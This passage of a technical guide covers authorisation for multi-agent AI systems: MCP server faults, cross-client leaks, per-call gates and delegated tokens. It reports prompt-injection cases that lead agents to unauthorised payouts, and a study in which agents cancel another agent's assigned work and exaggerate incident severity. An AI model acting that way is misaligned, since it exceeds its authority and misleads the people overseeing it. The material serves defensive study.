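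The shop doesn't have that problem, since it runs all three agents itself. It can give the orchestrator the public keys of the refund agent and the records agent in advance, and have it reject any card whose signature can't be verified with either key.

### Refusing the connection

For the shop's message server, the repair is a fixed series of checks each time an agent connects:

1. Find the session in the server's own records, and refuse if it doesn't exist or has ended.
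2. Look up which agent the key belongs to, and refuse if there is none. This record, not the name in the message, identifies the agent.
3. Confirm that this agent is on the session's member list.
4. If messages carry signatures, verify each one with a public key already on file for that agent, and reject any message the server has seen before.
5. Refuse if any check fails or can't finish.

The last rule covers errors as well as wrong answers. Ghumare shows that the A2A project's Python function for verifying cards raises an error if the signature is missing or invalid, which stops the program unless the developer's code handles it. To avoid crashes, a developer may log the error and let the program continue, but the program will then accept every forged card. Coral Server similarly logged unknown agents and let them stay.

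If the shop refuses connections when an error prevents it from checking credentials, an outage at the service that supplies the public keys will lock out honest agents and stop refunds. The shop can keep recent copies of the keys to get through a short outage. In a longer one, it should still refuse connections, because a customer who waits an hour for €80 loses less than the shop would by paying refunds to anyone who connected.

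An event stream can stay open for hours, so a check at the start isn't enough. If the shop removes the records agent from a session, the server has to close that agent's stream at once. Otherwise the agent can keep reading messages until it disconnects.

Louck and colleagues recommend combining CORAL's link between messages and connections with a required signature on every message. Even if the message server had a fault, the refund agent could then verify that the orchestrator wrote a request. The server would still need to check keys and membership, because signatures would not stop an intruder from reading the stream.

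Developers should also test with credentials that ought to fail. For the message server, these include a made-up key, another agent's key, a key from a session that has ended, and a real key with an invented name. An automated test can try each of them every time the code changes, and it passes only if the server closes the connection each time.

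## Tools that run under someone else's login

A clerk looking up an order may need two logins, one to the customer-records server and one from there to the hosted customer-management system. The records server normally stores the second login so that the clerk doesn't have to approve every lookup. If the server uses that login for any request without checking who sent it, an attacker can get the clerk's access to customer data without ever seeing the login token, which stays on the server.

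In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this fault caller identity confusion. They blame the way developers write servers rather than the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a server keep a login for later but doesn't specify who may use it.

### One login, two callers

Suppose the clerk approves the customer-records server at nine o'clock. The server stores the token it receives from the customer-management system in a global variable named `crm_token`. Before each lookup, it asks for a login only if that variable is empty. At five past nine, the records agent looks up order 5120. At ten past, an outsider who can reach the server calls the same tool with another customer's name. The variable isn't empty, so the outsider gets that customer's address.

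Huang and colleagues distinguish three patterns, which would treat the two callers like this:

| Pattern | Records agent's first call | Outsider's call before the clerk logs in | Outsider's call after the clerk logs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Works | Works | Works |
| One check, with the result cached for everyone | Works once the clerk has logged in | Server asks for a login | Works, under the clerk's login |
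| Check bound to the caller | Works once the clerk has logged in | Server asks for a login | Server asks the outsider for a login |

A cached login is easy to miss in testing. A developer who calls the tool before anyone has logged in sees a login request, which looks right. The fault appears only when one caller logs in and a different caller then uses the tool.

Making callers log in to the records server would keep out the outsider, but one caller's lookups could still run under another's login. Suppose a trainee and a clerk both have valid tokens for the records server, but the trainee may see customers in only one region while the clerk may see them all. If `crm_token` holds the clerk's login, the trainee's lookups run with the clerk's rights, and the customer-management system logs them under the clerk's name. If the trainee logged in first, the clerk's lookups for other regions fail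 for no obvious reason, and the shop may discover the fault when the clerk complains.

### Tracing a request through the code

To measure how common the fault is, Huang and colleagues wrote a program called MCPAuthChecker that analyses a server's source code. It can't just search for a standard login function, because each developer puts the check somewhere different. Instead, it follows what happens to a tool request:

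1. It finds the point where a request for a tool turns into running code. Servers connect tool names to code in different ways, and some build the list of tools only when they start. The program recognises seven styles.
2. From there it follows each function to the functions it calls, keeping track of how the caller's input passes between them.
3. It marks the paths that reach a sensitive operation, such as running a system command, changing a file, contacting another service or controlling a device.
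4. It looks for an authorisation check on each of those paths. It also records whether the check happens at startup or on every call, and whether the result depends on the caller.
5. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server and calls the tool. If the operation succeeds without an authorisation error, it treats the tool as usable under the existing login.

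In the customer-records server, the path runs from the lookup tool to the code that reads `crm_token`, and then to the request for customer data. The check on this path tests only whether that variable is empty, regardless of who is calling.

The team checked the program against 100 randomly chosen projects. The program found 94.08% of the tools in Python projects and all of those in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. It found 92.3% of the authorisation checks in Python projects and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, with false-positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8% respectively. When the program misses a check, it may count a secure server as insecure, so the final total of insecure servers could be somewhat too high.

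The live test has a weakness too. Huang and colleagues describe calls that succeed under an existing login, but they don't describe repeating a call under a second identity. A server that correctly remembers its first caller would also let that caller's next request through.

### What the 46.4% measures

Huang and colleagues classed 2,846 of the 6,137 servers they examined (46.4%) as insecure. They single out developer tools as particularly worrying because 52% were insecure. However, their breakdown by category covers only 5,400 servers: 2,554 secure ones and all 2,846 insecure ones. The overall rate on that smaller base is 52.7%, so developer tools are about average. Rates by category range from 45.7% for cloud servers to 62.2% for analytics servers.

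The paper sorts the insecure servers by type of fault. The groups overlap, presumably because one server can have several tools with different faults.

| Fault | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorisation check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result cached and reused | 242 |
| Checks while running that rely on shared memory or cover only some calls | 1,639 |

Huang and colleagues describe caching logins as more common than having no check at all, but the group made up clearly of servers that cache logins is the smallest. The largest group combines those servers with others whose checks are incomplete in different ways. The figures therefore don't show how many servers would let one caller use another's login.

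Popular projects were no safer. Of the 66 servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, 43 were insecure. The team also reviewed 87 MCP projects with more than 1,000 stars and found 8 with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Other people had already reported two of these faults, and the latest release of a third project had fixed its own. The other five were still in private disclosure when the paper came out. The review looked for a more specific danger than the automated analysis did, which helps explain why it found faults in a much smaller share of projects. A server that the automated analysis marks as insecure may be open to attack, but someone still has to show that the attack works.

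The 46.4% also comes from source code, which doesn't show where anyone runs a server or who can reach it. A server on the clerk's laptop that exchanges text only with the application that launched it has one caller, so a single stored login may be adequate. The same code becomes dangerous at a network address that several agents share. The 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues found refers to running public servers that required no authentication. Adding or comparing the two percentages would make little sense, since one project in the source-code study might have thousands of installations or none.

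Huang and colleagues give several examples of what an attacker could do:

- A server for the version-control program Git passed a caller's input into Git commands without checking who sent it. Git can launch other programs, such as a text editor, so an attacker could use its settings to run commands of their own.
- Other servers let any caller take screenshots, move the mouse and type on the host machine. An attacker could use them to click through a confirmation meant for the user.
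- A server for the workplace chat service Slack and another for Amazon cloud costs logged in once, at startup, with powerful credentials. Anyone who could call the Slack server's tools could read or post messages without having a Slack token.

The last example is closest to the shop's records server. Slack receives a valid token from the server it expects, so it can't detect that a different caller triggered the request. The researchers tested this only on their own machines, not on live systems.

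### A login that opens every tool

The customer-records server must check which tools each caller may use, even if it keeps their logins separate. Suppose it offers tools for looking up an order, exporting all customers and deleting a customer, and the records agent's token permits only lookups. If the server checks only that the token is valid before running the requested tool, the agent can delete customers too.

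Developers can create an authorisation gap by adding checks one tool at a time. The lookup and deletion tools might each begin with a line that checks the token's scope, but a colleague who adds the export tool six months later might forget that line. The omission causes no error, and every test with an authorised agent still succeeds.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) lists missing checks after login among the faults identified from 833 GitHub discussions. Its example is basic-memory, a server that stores notes for AI applications, where developers discussed code paths that had no access control.

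They also surveyed 55 developers of MCP servers, and 40% had encountered such a fault. Of those who had, 55% rated it major and 18% critical, and a third said it took a lot of effort to diagnose. The survey asked whether developers had ever encountered the fault, so it doesn't show what share of servers have it. Only about 4.6% of the people invited took part, and they may have had more trouble with their servers than those who didn't. Public bug reports may instead undercount security faults, because, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out, developers may find them in private audits and never discuss them openly.

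The shop can put the check in the one piece of code that receives all tool requests, so that developers don't have to remember to add it to each tool. That code needs a list of tools and the scope each one requires. If someone adds an export tool without adding it to the list, the server should refuse to run it.

A gateway in front of the server can apply the same list. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol has required network requests to include the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. The message body also contains the name, and the two must match. Otherwise a caller could name the lookup tool in the header, pass the gateway, and have the server run the deletion tool named in the body.

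### Leaks between customers

When one hosted server works for many companies, confusing two callers can expose one company's data to another. This happened at Asana, which makes software for planning and tracking work. It launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug might have let users see other organisations' data. The bug seems to have been there since the launch (UpGuard, 2025).

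Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected. The data could include tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files. Asana found no sign of an attack, and UpGuard reports no indication that anyone viewed another company's data. Asana still asked customers to review what they had recently accessed and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

Asana kept the server offline until 17 June. SANS reports that it also reset all connections, so users had to reconnect by hand. Lyons notes in The Register that Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error. The cause could have been a login stored for the wrong customer, a database query that didn't filter by company, or something else. Requiring users to log in did not keep the companies' data apart, whatever the cause was.

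GitHub's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (2026) describes another leak, caused by two faults in the official TypeScript SDK for MCP. Both arose when a developer used one object to serve several clients.

Each MCP request carries a number, and the server puts the same number on its answer so that the client can match them. The MCP SDK's standard client starts counting at 0, so different clients often use the same numbers. Suppose a hosted records server serves two shops through one shared connection object. The first shop's agent sends request 3. Before the answer is ready, the second shop's agent sends its own request 3. The object now links that number to the second shop's connection, so it sends the first shop's customer data there. The second shop's client accepts the data because it is waiting for an answer to request 3.

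The other fault affected developers who made a new connection object for each client but shared the server object behind them. Progress updates and questions sent by a tool partway through its work could then reach the wrong client. For example, the payments server's request for a clerk to confirm a refund might appear on someone else's screen.

GitHub published the advisory in February 2026, rated the flaw's severity high, and named version 1.26.0 as the fix. That version stops with an error if a developer tries to share the objects in these ways. A server has to create new ones for each request, or for each session if it still uses sessions. The flaw did not affect programs with a single client, such as a code editor on a developer's own machine, so a developer could have tested a vulnerable server locally without seeing a problem.

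GitLab's *mcp-handler has a tool response leak across concurrent client sessions* (2026) covers a package that relied on the faulty kit. It reports that clients could share "authentication context" as well as results. If so, one client's request might run with another's rights. GitHub's longer description covers only misdirected messages, so the evidence for this more serious outcome is weaker.

### What changed when MCP dropped sessions

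Until July 2026, an obvious way to keep callers apart was to store each login under a session. Huang and colleagues recommend that the server create a session during the opening handshake, tie the login to it, and refuse tool calls from any connection without a session.

However, a session did not reliably identify a caller, because applications used sessions differently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications opened one at launch and used it for every conversation until they closed. There was no convention for whether a sub-agent shared its parent's session or had its own. If the shop's agents shared one session, a login stored under it would work for the refund agent as well as the records agent.

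The current version of MCP has neither the handshake nor sessions, so developers can't use Huang and colleagues' fix as written. Their sample code also compares the stored client ID with a name the caller supplies, without verifying that name, so an attacker who knew the name could pass the check.

The change does remove some risks. Akamai, which sells network security services, points out that attackers can no longer hijack a protocol session. A server that needs a clerk's confirmation now returns the question as its reply to the original request, and the client resends the request with the answer. The server no longer has to find the right open connection for a separate message, a step that could go wrong in the TypeScript kit.

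But a server can still keep `crm_token` in memory and use it for everyone. The protocol is stateless in that each request contains what the server needs to interpret it, but it doesn't limit what the server's own code stores. GitHub also found that the faults in the TypeScript kit were most common in servers that ran without sessions, as all servers on the new version do. Developers who move older code to that version should check that it doesn't share objects between requests.

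Servers now issue identifiers called handles in place of sessions, and a handle can stand for a stored login. In one of Alexander's examples, a tool connects to a database and returns a connection ID, which the caller includes with each query. If the server accepts that ID from anyone, whoever has it can query the database through the first caller's connection.

Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs and in the instructions that agents give to sub-agents, so having a handle shouldn't be enough to get access. A server without authentication has nothing else to check, so the handle works like a bearer token. For that case, Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. The random bits make the handle practically impossible to guess, but someone who copies it from a log can still use it until it expires.

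Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that a handle planted or read through prompt injection is a valid credential on servers that lack authentication or ignore MCP's guidance. If the records server checks each handle against the verified token, it will reject a stolen handle. It will also reject a handle that an attacker plants in the records agent's instructions to try to make the agent save customer data in the attacker's workspace.

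Long-running tasks need the same check. Kale argues that a server should tie each task to an identity instead of a connection. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that MCP's Tasks extension no longer has an operation for listing tasks, because servers could not limit it safely without sessions. A caller now must know a task's identifier to ask about it, and the server must still check that the task belongs to that caller.

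### Keeping the login and checking the caller

As Huang and colleagues accept, stored logins make servers easier to use and let agents work unattended. If the clerk had to approve every lookup, there might be dozens of prompts a day, and the clerk would soon approve them without reading them. The agent that reconciles accounts overnight couldn't work if someone had to log in at 3 a.m.

A server can have these benefits without sharing a login between callers. In place of one variable, the customer-records server needs a table of logins, each stored under the user, the agent and the outside service it is for:

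| User | Agent | Service | Stored login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Records agent | Customer-management system | The clerk's token |
| Trainee | Records agent | Customer-management system | The trainee's token |
| None | Overnight agent | Customer-management system | The agent's own token |

For each request, the server verifies the caller's token, reads the user and agent from it, and looks for a matching row. If there is none, it asks the user to log in. The trainee therefore gets their own access, no matter who logged in first. When the clerk leaves the company, the shop can delete the clerk's rows without affecting anyone else, which it couldn't do reliably if the server kept a single token with no record of its owner.

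Model Context Protocol advises storing state under the user's verified ID. The table also includes the agent, because the clerk may have approved the records agent but not the refund agent. With 20 clerks and two agents that need customer data, the shop would have up to 40 approvals instead of one, though each clerk would see only two prompts until the logins expired.

This works only if each agent has its own credential. If two agents share an API key, the server would find the same table row for both.

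Huang and colleagues also suggest running servers in a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and networks they can reach. This would limit the damage from the Git server, for example, by keeping an attacker's commands away from the rest of the machine. It would do little to protect the customer-records server, which has to reach the customer-management system and uses the same connection for an outsider's lookup as for the clerk's.

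The shop has only one account at its card processor, so a table of logins doesn't help the payments server either. The server has to check the clerk's €200 limit itself before it uses that account.

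## Access control in the client or the model

The shop could enforce the clerk's €200 refund limit in four places:

| Where the shop puts the limit | How an attacker gets past it |
|---|---|
| The form in the support application | Sends the request without using the form |
| The refund agent's written instructions | Plants text that persuades the model to ignore them |
| The refund agent's program code | Steals the agent's token and contacts the payments server directly |
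| The payments server | Has to find a fault in the check or break into the server |

An access rule constrains an attacker only if it runs where the attacker can't skip or change it. Checks elsewhere are still useful. For example, a form that rejects an over-limit payment of €250 saves an honest clerk a failed request. But the payments server has to check the amount again, without relying on the form.

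### Tools that are hidden but still run

Listing an MCP server's tools and calling one of them are separate requests, and different code usually handles each. A developer who wants to stop agents from using a dangerous tool may therefore remove it from the list but leave the code that runs it unchanged.

Operators of mcp-server-kubernetes, a tool server for managing Kubernetes (a system that runs programs across many machines), could restrict the server to read-only tools, non-destructive tools, or a list of their own. CIRCL's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run from Luxembourg, explains that these settings shortened the list of tools but did not restrict calls. In tests on a live cluster, the deletion tool was missing from the list under all three settings, but direct calls to it still worked.

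The server could also require a token, but the token only controlled who could connect. A client meant to have a single read-only tool could log in and delete things. The damage it could do depended on the server's own account, which on test systems often has full control of the cluster. NVD's *CVE-2026-46519 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, lists it as incorrect authorisation. Version 3.6.0 fixed it by applying the same filter to calls.

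Ordinary agent software calls only the tools on the list it receives, so an operator who tested the settings with it would have seen them work. The fault appears only when someone writes the request by hand.

Obot, a gateway through which a company's staff reach MCP servers, had a similar fault. If an administrator gave only two people in human resources access to the personnel system, nobody else would see that server in Obot's menu. But any logged-in user who knew the server's ID could call its tools, and the calls ran under the login that Obot had stored. According to Corgea's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id}*, Obot worked out the user's rights correctly during login, but a separate check, meant for the web interface, then granted access by mistake, and one passing check was enough. GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026) rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 and lists 0.21.1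 as the fixed version.

The simplest protection is to have one function decide both which tools a caller sees and which it may run. The server library Myko returns an error when a caller tries to run a hidden tool, just as it does for an unknown one. But over a network, it reads the list of hidden tools from the request's headers. An attacker who writes the request can leave those headers out, so this protects the server only if a gateway in front of it sets them.

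### A public key to an unprotected database

Many web applications let code in the user's browser contact the database directly, a design that the database host Supabase supports. The web page contains a key that identifies the project, and database rules called row-level security decide which rows each user may read or change. The key can safely be public only if those rules are in place, because otherwise anyone who has it can use the whole database.

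Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, published the key but had not set up the rules. Its founder had AI write all the code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how Wiz's researchers browsed the site like any visitor and found the key within minutes. They then queried the database for agents' names and login tokens. A protected database would have returned nothing or an error, but Moltbook's returned the tokens of the site's most popular agents.

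The database contained tokens for 1.5 million agents. Each token gave full control of one agent's Moltbook account, so an attacker could post and send messages as that agent. A token did not by itself give control of the agent's software or its owner's computer. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, since anyone could register as many as they liked. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 February that the database also held thousands of private messages between agents and over 35,000 email addresses. In some of the messages, agents had shared keys for OpenAI's services.

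The public key also allowed changes, so an attacker could do harm without any of the tokens. Wiz's researchers confirmed this by editing a live post. Anyone could have used the same access for prompt injection, by putting instructions into posts that thousands of agents would read. Wiz does not report whether anyone did, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault.

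Moltbook's first fix came 83 minutes after Wiz's report. It protected the tables of agents and their owners but left private messages readable and posts editable. Moltbook took another hour and a half to close those gaps and protect several more tables that the researchers found in the meantime. Replacing the key would not have helped, because the new one would have been in the web page too.

The shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If its support page downloaded every order and then hid those outside the trainee's region, the trainee could still read the hidden ones with the browser's built-in developer tools.

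### Rules that only the model enforces

The shop could write its refund rules into the refund agent's instructions, telling it never to refund more than the price of the order and to send refunds only to the card that was charged. The model would usually follow these rules, but planted text could still lead it to break them.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call after reading planted text that presented the call as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual rates ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The tests ran in a sandbox and measured attempts rather than successful thefts.

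Mistral Large attempted the call in 2.7% of trials when the planted text was crude, and in 45.9% when it was worded to fit the task. A team that tests its agent only with crude attacks could easily conclude that the agent is safe.

Since some models will make such calls, the software that carries them out has to be able to refuse. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The first two are general frameworks for building agents. In outline, they handle a call like this:

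1. The model produces the name of a tool and values for its arguments.
2. The framework looks for a tool with that name among those the developer supplied.
3. It may check that the values have the right form, for example that an amount is a number.
4. It runs the tool.

The developer controls which tools the agent has, an approach Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. Per-call authorisation would also check whether a given caller may use a tool with particular values, but none of the three packages does this by default. LangChain lets developers attach code that observes calls, but that code can't reliably stop a call through its return value. Stripe's toolkit can limit an agent to certain actions and to what its API key permits. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

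### One payout through five checks

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrates the gap with a merchant's payout account, the bank account that receives its takings. An attacker's text leads the model to call `update_payout_account` with the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain runs the call because the tool exists, the agent is allowed to use it, and the account number is a correctly formed string. The merchant's future takings then go to the attacker.

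The proposed remedy is ScopeGate, a program that checks each call before the tool runs. The operator gives it a policy in which the only approved account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

| Stage | Check | Call with the attacker's account | Call with the merchant's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists this tool | Passes | Passes |
| Authorisation | Every restricted value is on its approved list | Fails, so the tool never runs | Passes |
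| Money ceiling | Any payment or refund is a finite amount from zero up to the limit | Not reached | Not needed, as the call has no amount |
| Idempotency | The application has supplied a key for recognising repeats, if the tool needs one | Not reached | Passes if the key is there |
| Default deny | The call has passed every other stage | Not reached | Passes, and the tool runs |

This works only if the policy comes from outside the model. The attacker's text can change the account in the call but not the list of approved accounts. If a model wrote or updated that list, the attacker could try to get the new account added to it.

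A check can also fail because of how its comparison is written. An early version of ScopeGate refused any amount greater than the ceiling, but it let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which every such comparison is false. ScopeGate's own tests caught the error, and the gate now accepts an amount only if the comparison confirms it is within the range.

ScopeGate's fixed values would not be enough for the shop's refunds. The planted request for €190 is under a €200 ceiling, and the shop can't list in advance every card it might need to refund. The payments server has to look up order 5120 and compare the request with the order's €80 price and the card used to pay for it. It also has to check whether the idempotency key has been used before, because ScopeGate checks only that the request includes one.

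### How far the tests go

In the main demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic sent the same scripted call through LangChain with and without ScopeGate. Without it, the payout account changed. With it, the gate refused at the authorisation stage and nothing changed. Three further tests measured how well the gate holds up:

- It let through none of 48 prepared attacks, which included account names with invisible characters or lookalike letters, misspelt tool names and strange amounts.
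- A model, GLM-5.2, had 40 attempts to get past the gate and saw the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and the gate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed and two were legitimate.
- The gate refused none of 10 legitimate calls.

The first result is less impressive than it looks, since a comparison with an exact list automatically rejects every variation on an account name. Those tests mainly check for programming errors like the one with NaN. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show that the gate rarely refuses legitimate calls. A gate that refused 10% of such calls would still allow all ten about a third of the time.

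One author wrote the gate, the attacks and the policy, and the payments were simulated. The demonstration establishes that LangChain's default path runs a well-formed call to an attacker's account, and anyone can repeat it with the published code. It doesn't show how many companies rely on that default, or how well ScopeGate would work with a large and changing policy.

### Whose job is the check?

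The frameworks' makers mostly leave authorisation to the companies that use the frameworks. LangChain accepts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it exploits a flaw in the framework's own code, and it considers it expected behaviour when a developer's tools run as designed. Its *Security policy* advises developers to limit permissions and to assume that a model may use a credential in any way those permissions allow. Microsoft describes security in its Agent Framework as a shared responsibility. It tells developers to treat the arguments a model supplies to tools as untrusted and check them against known good values, but tools run without approval unless the developer requires it.

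They have a point, because LangChain has no built-in information about the clerk's €200 limit or the €80 cost of order 5120. Mellafe Zuvic also describes the defaults as documented design choices that leave the check to the integrator, not as vulnerabilities.

An integrator may still forget to add a check. To guard against this, a framework could have developers mark the tools that move money or change data, and block each marked tool until it has a check. The framework would need to verify only that a check exists, not what rule it applies. Narrow permissions also don't fully replace a check on values, because the shop's account at the card processor has to be able to refund any order.

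Stripe has put some of the access control into its own service. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documents a hosted tool server, which Mellafe Zuvic did not audit, and marks creating a refund and sending money as needing human confirmation. From December 2026 the server also rejects full-access keys, so an agent that can't use OAuth needs a key made for agents, with only the permissions it requires. Setting up a new recipient is not marked as needing confirmation, so if an attacker gets an agent to add one, the person who confirms the payment has to notice it.

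Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* shows developers who build their own agents how to pause a refund until a person approves it. The pause is ordinary code, so the model can't skip it. But the person also sees a language model's assessment of the request, and planted text might sway that assessment too.

ScopeGate can run inside the agent's application, next to it, or at a central gateway, as long as every call passes through it. Inside the refund agent's application, it would stop a hijacked model but not a thief who has the agent's token and contacts the payments server directly. If the shop adds its own gate, it should therefore run the check in the payments server or at a gateway that callers can't bypass.

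### When nobody can list the right values

A list of approved values suits payouts because a merchant has only one or two bank accounts. It suits an email assistant less well, because the assistant may need to write to people the operator couldn't have listed in advance. The assistant will often fail if it can write only to listed addresses, but allowing every address would remove the protection.

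*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested an alternative that checks where a value came from. The operator marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as the text of a retrieved document. The gate blocks a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, if it appears only in untrusted sources. In the shop, the gate would block a card number that came only from a customer's delivery note but allow the same number if the clerk typed it.

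They compared AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the limits for each task. Both ran on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, using GPT-4o. Progent's limits often blocked legitimate calls because the model had not included the values those calls needed. Under attack, Progent completed 59.64% of the tasks and AgentCap completed 74.88%, with about the same protection. This only partly supports the objection to fixed values, because a list written by a person who knows the business might do better than one a model infers from the task.

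Without any gate, attacks succeeded in 45.63% of cases with GPT-4o and 33.23% with GPT-5.4. AgentCap reduced these figures to 5.09% and zero. When there was no attack, it also lowered the share of completed tasks, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks did not adapt to the defence.

Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy had not marked an argument as sensitive or a source as untrusted. The operator therefore still has to write a good policy, though one that lists sources instead of values. Such a rule would also block some legitimate tasks. For example, if the clerk asks an agent to pay an attached invoice, the supplier's account number may appear only in that invoice.

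*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) separates the data earlier in the process. An agent with few privileges reads untrusted text, while a trusted agent sees only a reference to it. On AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks to zero and raised the rate at which agents completed tasks securely from 27.84% to 55.67%, though they still left many tasks incomplete.

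The shop can combine these approaches. It should look up the correct value where it has a record of one, as it does for refunds, and check the value's source where it doesn't.

### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its task without any planted text. Suppose the shop runs two refund agents and assigns each its own orders, but both have tokens that cover all refunds. The payments server will let either agent change refunds on the other's orders, although neither has been asked to.

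*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) studied when agents take actions that their tools permit but their instructions do not authorise. In a simulated software company, two agents running the same model each had to prepare a release before a deadline, and both needed the same limited pool of machines. Written instructions assigned one release to each agent, but their tools also let them cancel or restart the other's. Kanchi varied three conditions: whether the agents competed, whether the list of possible actions included ones against the other agent's release, and whether that list stated what those actions would achieve. Kanchi ran each of the eight combinations 52 times with each of three models.

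When the agents competed, each agent's reward was 50 + (own score − other's score) / 2. An agent whose release was failing, with a score of 0, received a reward of 0 if the other scored 100. It could raise its reward to 50 by cancelling the other agent's work and so reducing the other's score to 0.

| Conditions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not listed, with or without competition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
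| Listed, no competition, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

*Runs out of 52 in which an agent interfered with the other's release.*

The tools for interfering were available in every run, so the agents' behaviour changed because of how the options were presented. Hiding a tool is therefore useful, since an agent is less likely to take an action it isn't shown, but it is not a reliable barrier. In a smaller test in a second setting, GLM-5 interfered in one of ten runs even when the action was not listed.

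Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs, but only 20 of those runs matched the conditions under which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 had each interfered in nine runs out of ten. The newer models mostly gave harm to the other agent as their reason for not interfering, and much less often the limits of their assignment. They might therefore still exceed an assignment when they see no harm in doing so.

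Kanchi then tested two defences in the second setting, where agents handled security incidents and competed for a shared slot. One was a fixed rule that refused any action on an incident not assigned to the caller. The other was a smaller model that judged each call before it ran. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek in 24. Both defences blocked all interference. The fixed rule was certain to do this, because it refuses exactly what the study counts as interference. The effect on deadlines is more informative. Without a defence, the other agent missed its deadline in 15 of the Claude runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs, compared with at most one when a defence was in place.

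The study is small and simulated, with two agents at a time. In the release setting, the agent that started behind didn't finish its own work in any run, so the results don't show that agents gave up an honest approach that would have succeeded.

Neither defence stopped agents from exaggerating the severity of their own incidents to get the shared slot. Each agent was allowed to set that value, and in one run this made the other agent miss its deadline. A refund agent could similarly record an undamaged item as broken. The order, amount and card would be correct, so the payments server could catch the false report only by comparing it with a record the agent can't edit, such as the warehouse's inspection of the returned parcel.

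## Limiting authority as one agent delegates to another

Handling a refund requires authority to read orders and to pay out money. The orchestrator needs both so that it can pass them on to the agents that do the work. The quickest way to get those agents running is to send each a copy of the orchestrator's token, which both tool servers accept. The records agent, whose job is to look up data, can then issue refunds too, and so can anyone who hijacks its model by planting instructions in a delivery note.

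The payments server also can't distinguish the agents, because they all present the same token. If the orchestrator obtained that token with its own login, the server can't identify which clerk requested a refund, so it can't apply that clerk's €200 limit. If the records agent misbehaves, the shop can stop it only by revoking the token that every agent uses.

### Authority that can only shrink

A safer system follows one rule each time an agent hands on part of its task:

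authority(n+1) ⊆ authority(n)

Here authority(n) is the set of requests that the token at step n permits, and ⊆ means that one set lies wholly inside the other. Each agent therefore gets at most what the agent before it had. For the refund on order 5120, the clerk delegates to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator delegates to the refund agent:

| | Clerk (n = 0) | Orchestrator (n = 1) | Refund agent (n = 2) |
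|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read orders, issue refunds, edit customer details | Read orders, issue refunds | Issue refunds |
| Orders | All | 5120 | 5120 |
| Largest refund | €200 | €200 | €80 |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 14:15 | 14:05 |

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a proposal for an internet standard, describes how a server can compare two such tokens. Every action in the new token must also be in the old one. Every limit in the old token must appear in the new one and be at least as strict, and the new token must not expire later. The payments server would reject a refund agent's token that allowed a €250 refund or expired at 14:30. It would also reject one that left out the refund limit, because that token would allow refunds of any size.

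The rule limits each token but not the total across tokens. Suppose the clerk lets the orchestrator refund up to €200 across a batch of orders, and the orchestrator starts three sub-agents with a €200 token each. Every token obeys the rule, yet together the three agents can pay out €600. Asor's token format doesn't limit how many sub-agents one agent may authorise, and leaves that to the system that issues the tokens. To keep the total within €200, some program has to add up what all three have refunded.

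### Asking the authorisation server for a narrower token

The OAuth extension RFC 8693, called token exchange, lets a program trade one token for another. The refund could use it like this:

1. The orchestrator sends its token to the authorisation server and asks for one addressed to the refund agent and limited to refunds.
2. The authorisation server checks the token and the orchestrator's own credential, then issues the narrower token. The clerk is still its subject.
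3. The orchestrator sends this token to the refund agent along with the task.
4. The refund agent exchanges it for another, addressed to the payments server. The new token has the clerk as its subject and the refund agent in a field called "act", short for actor. A second "act" field inside the first can record the orchestrator.
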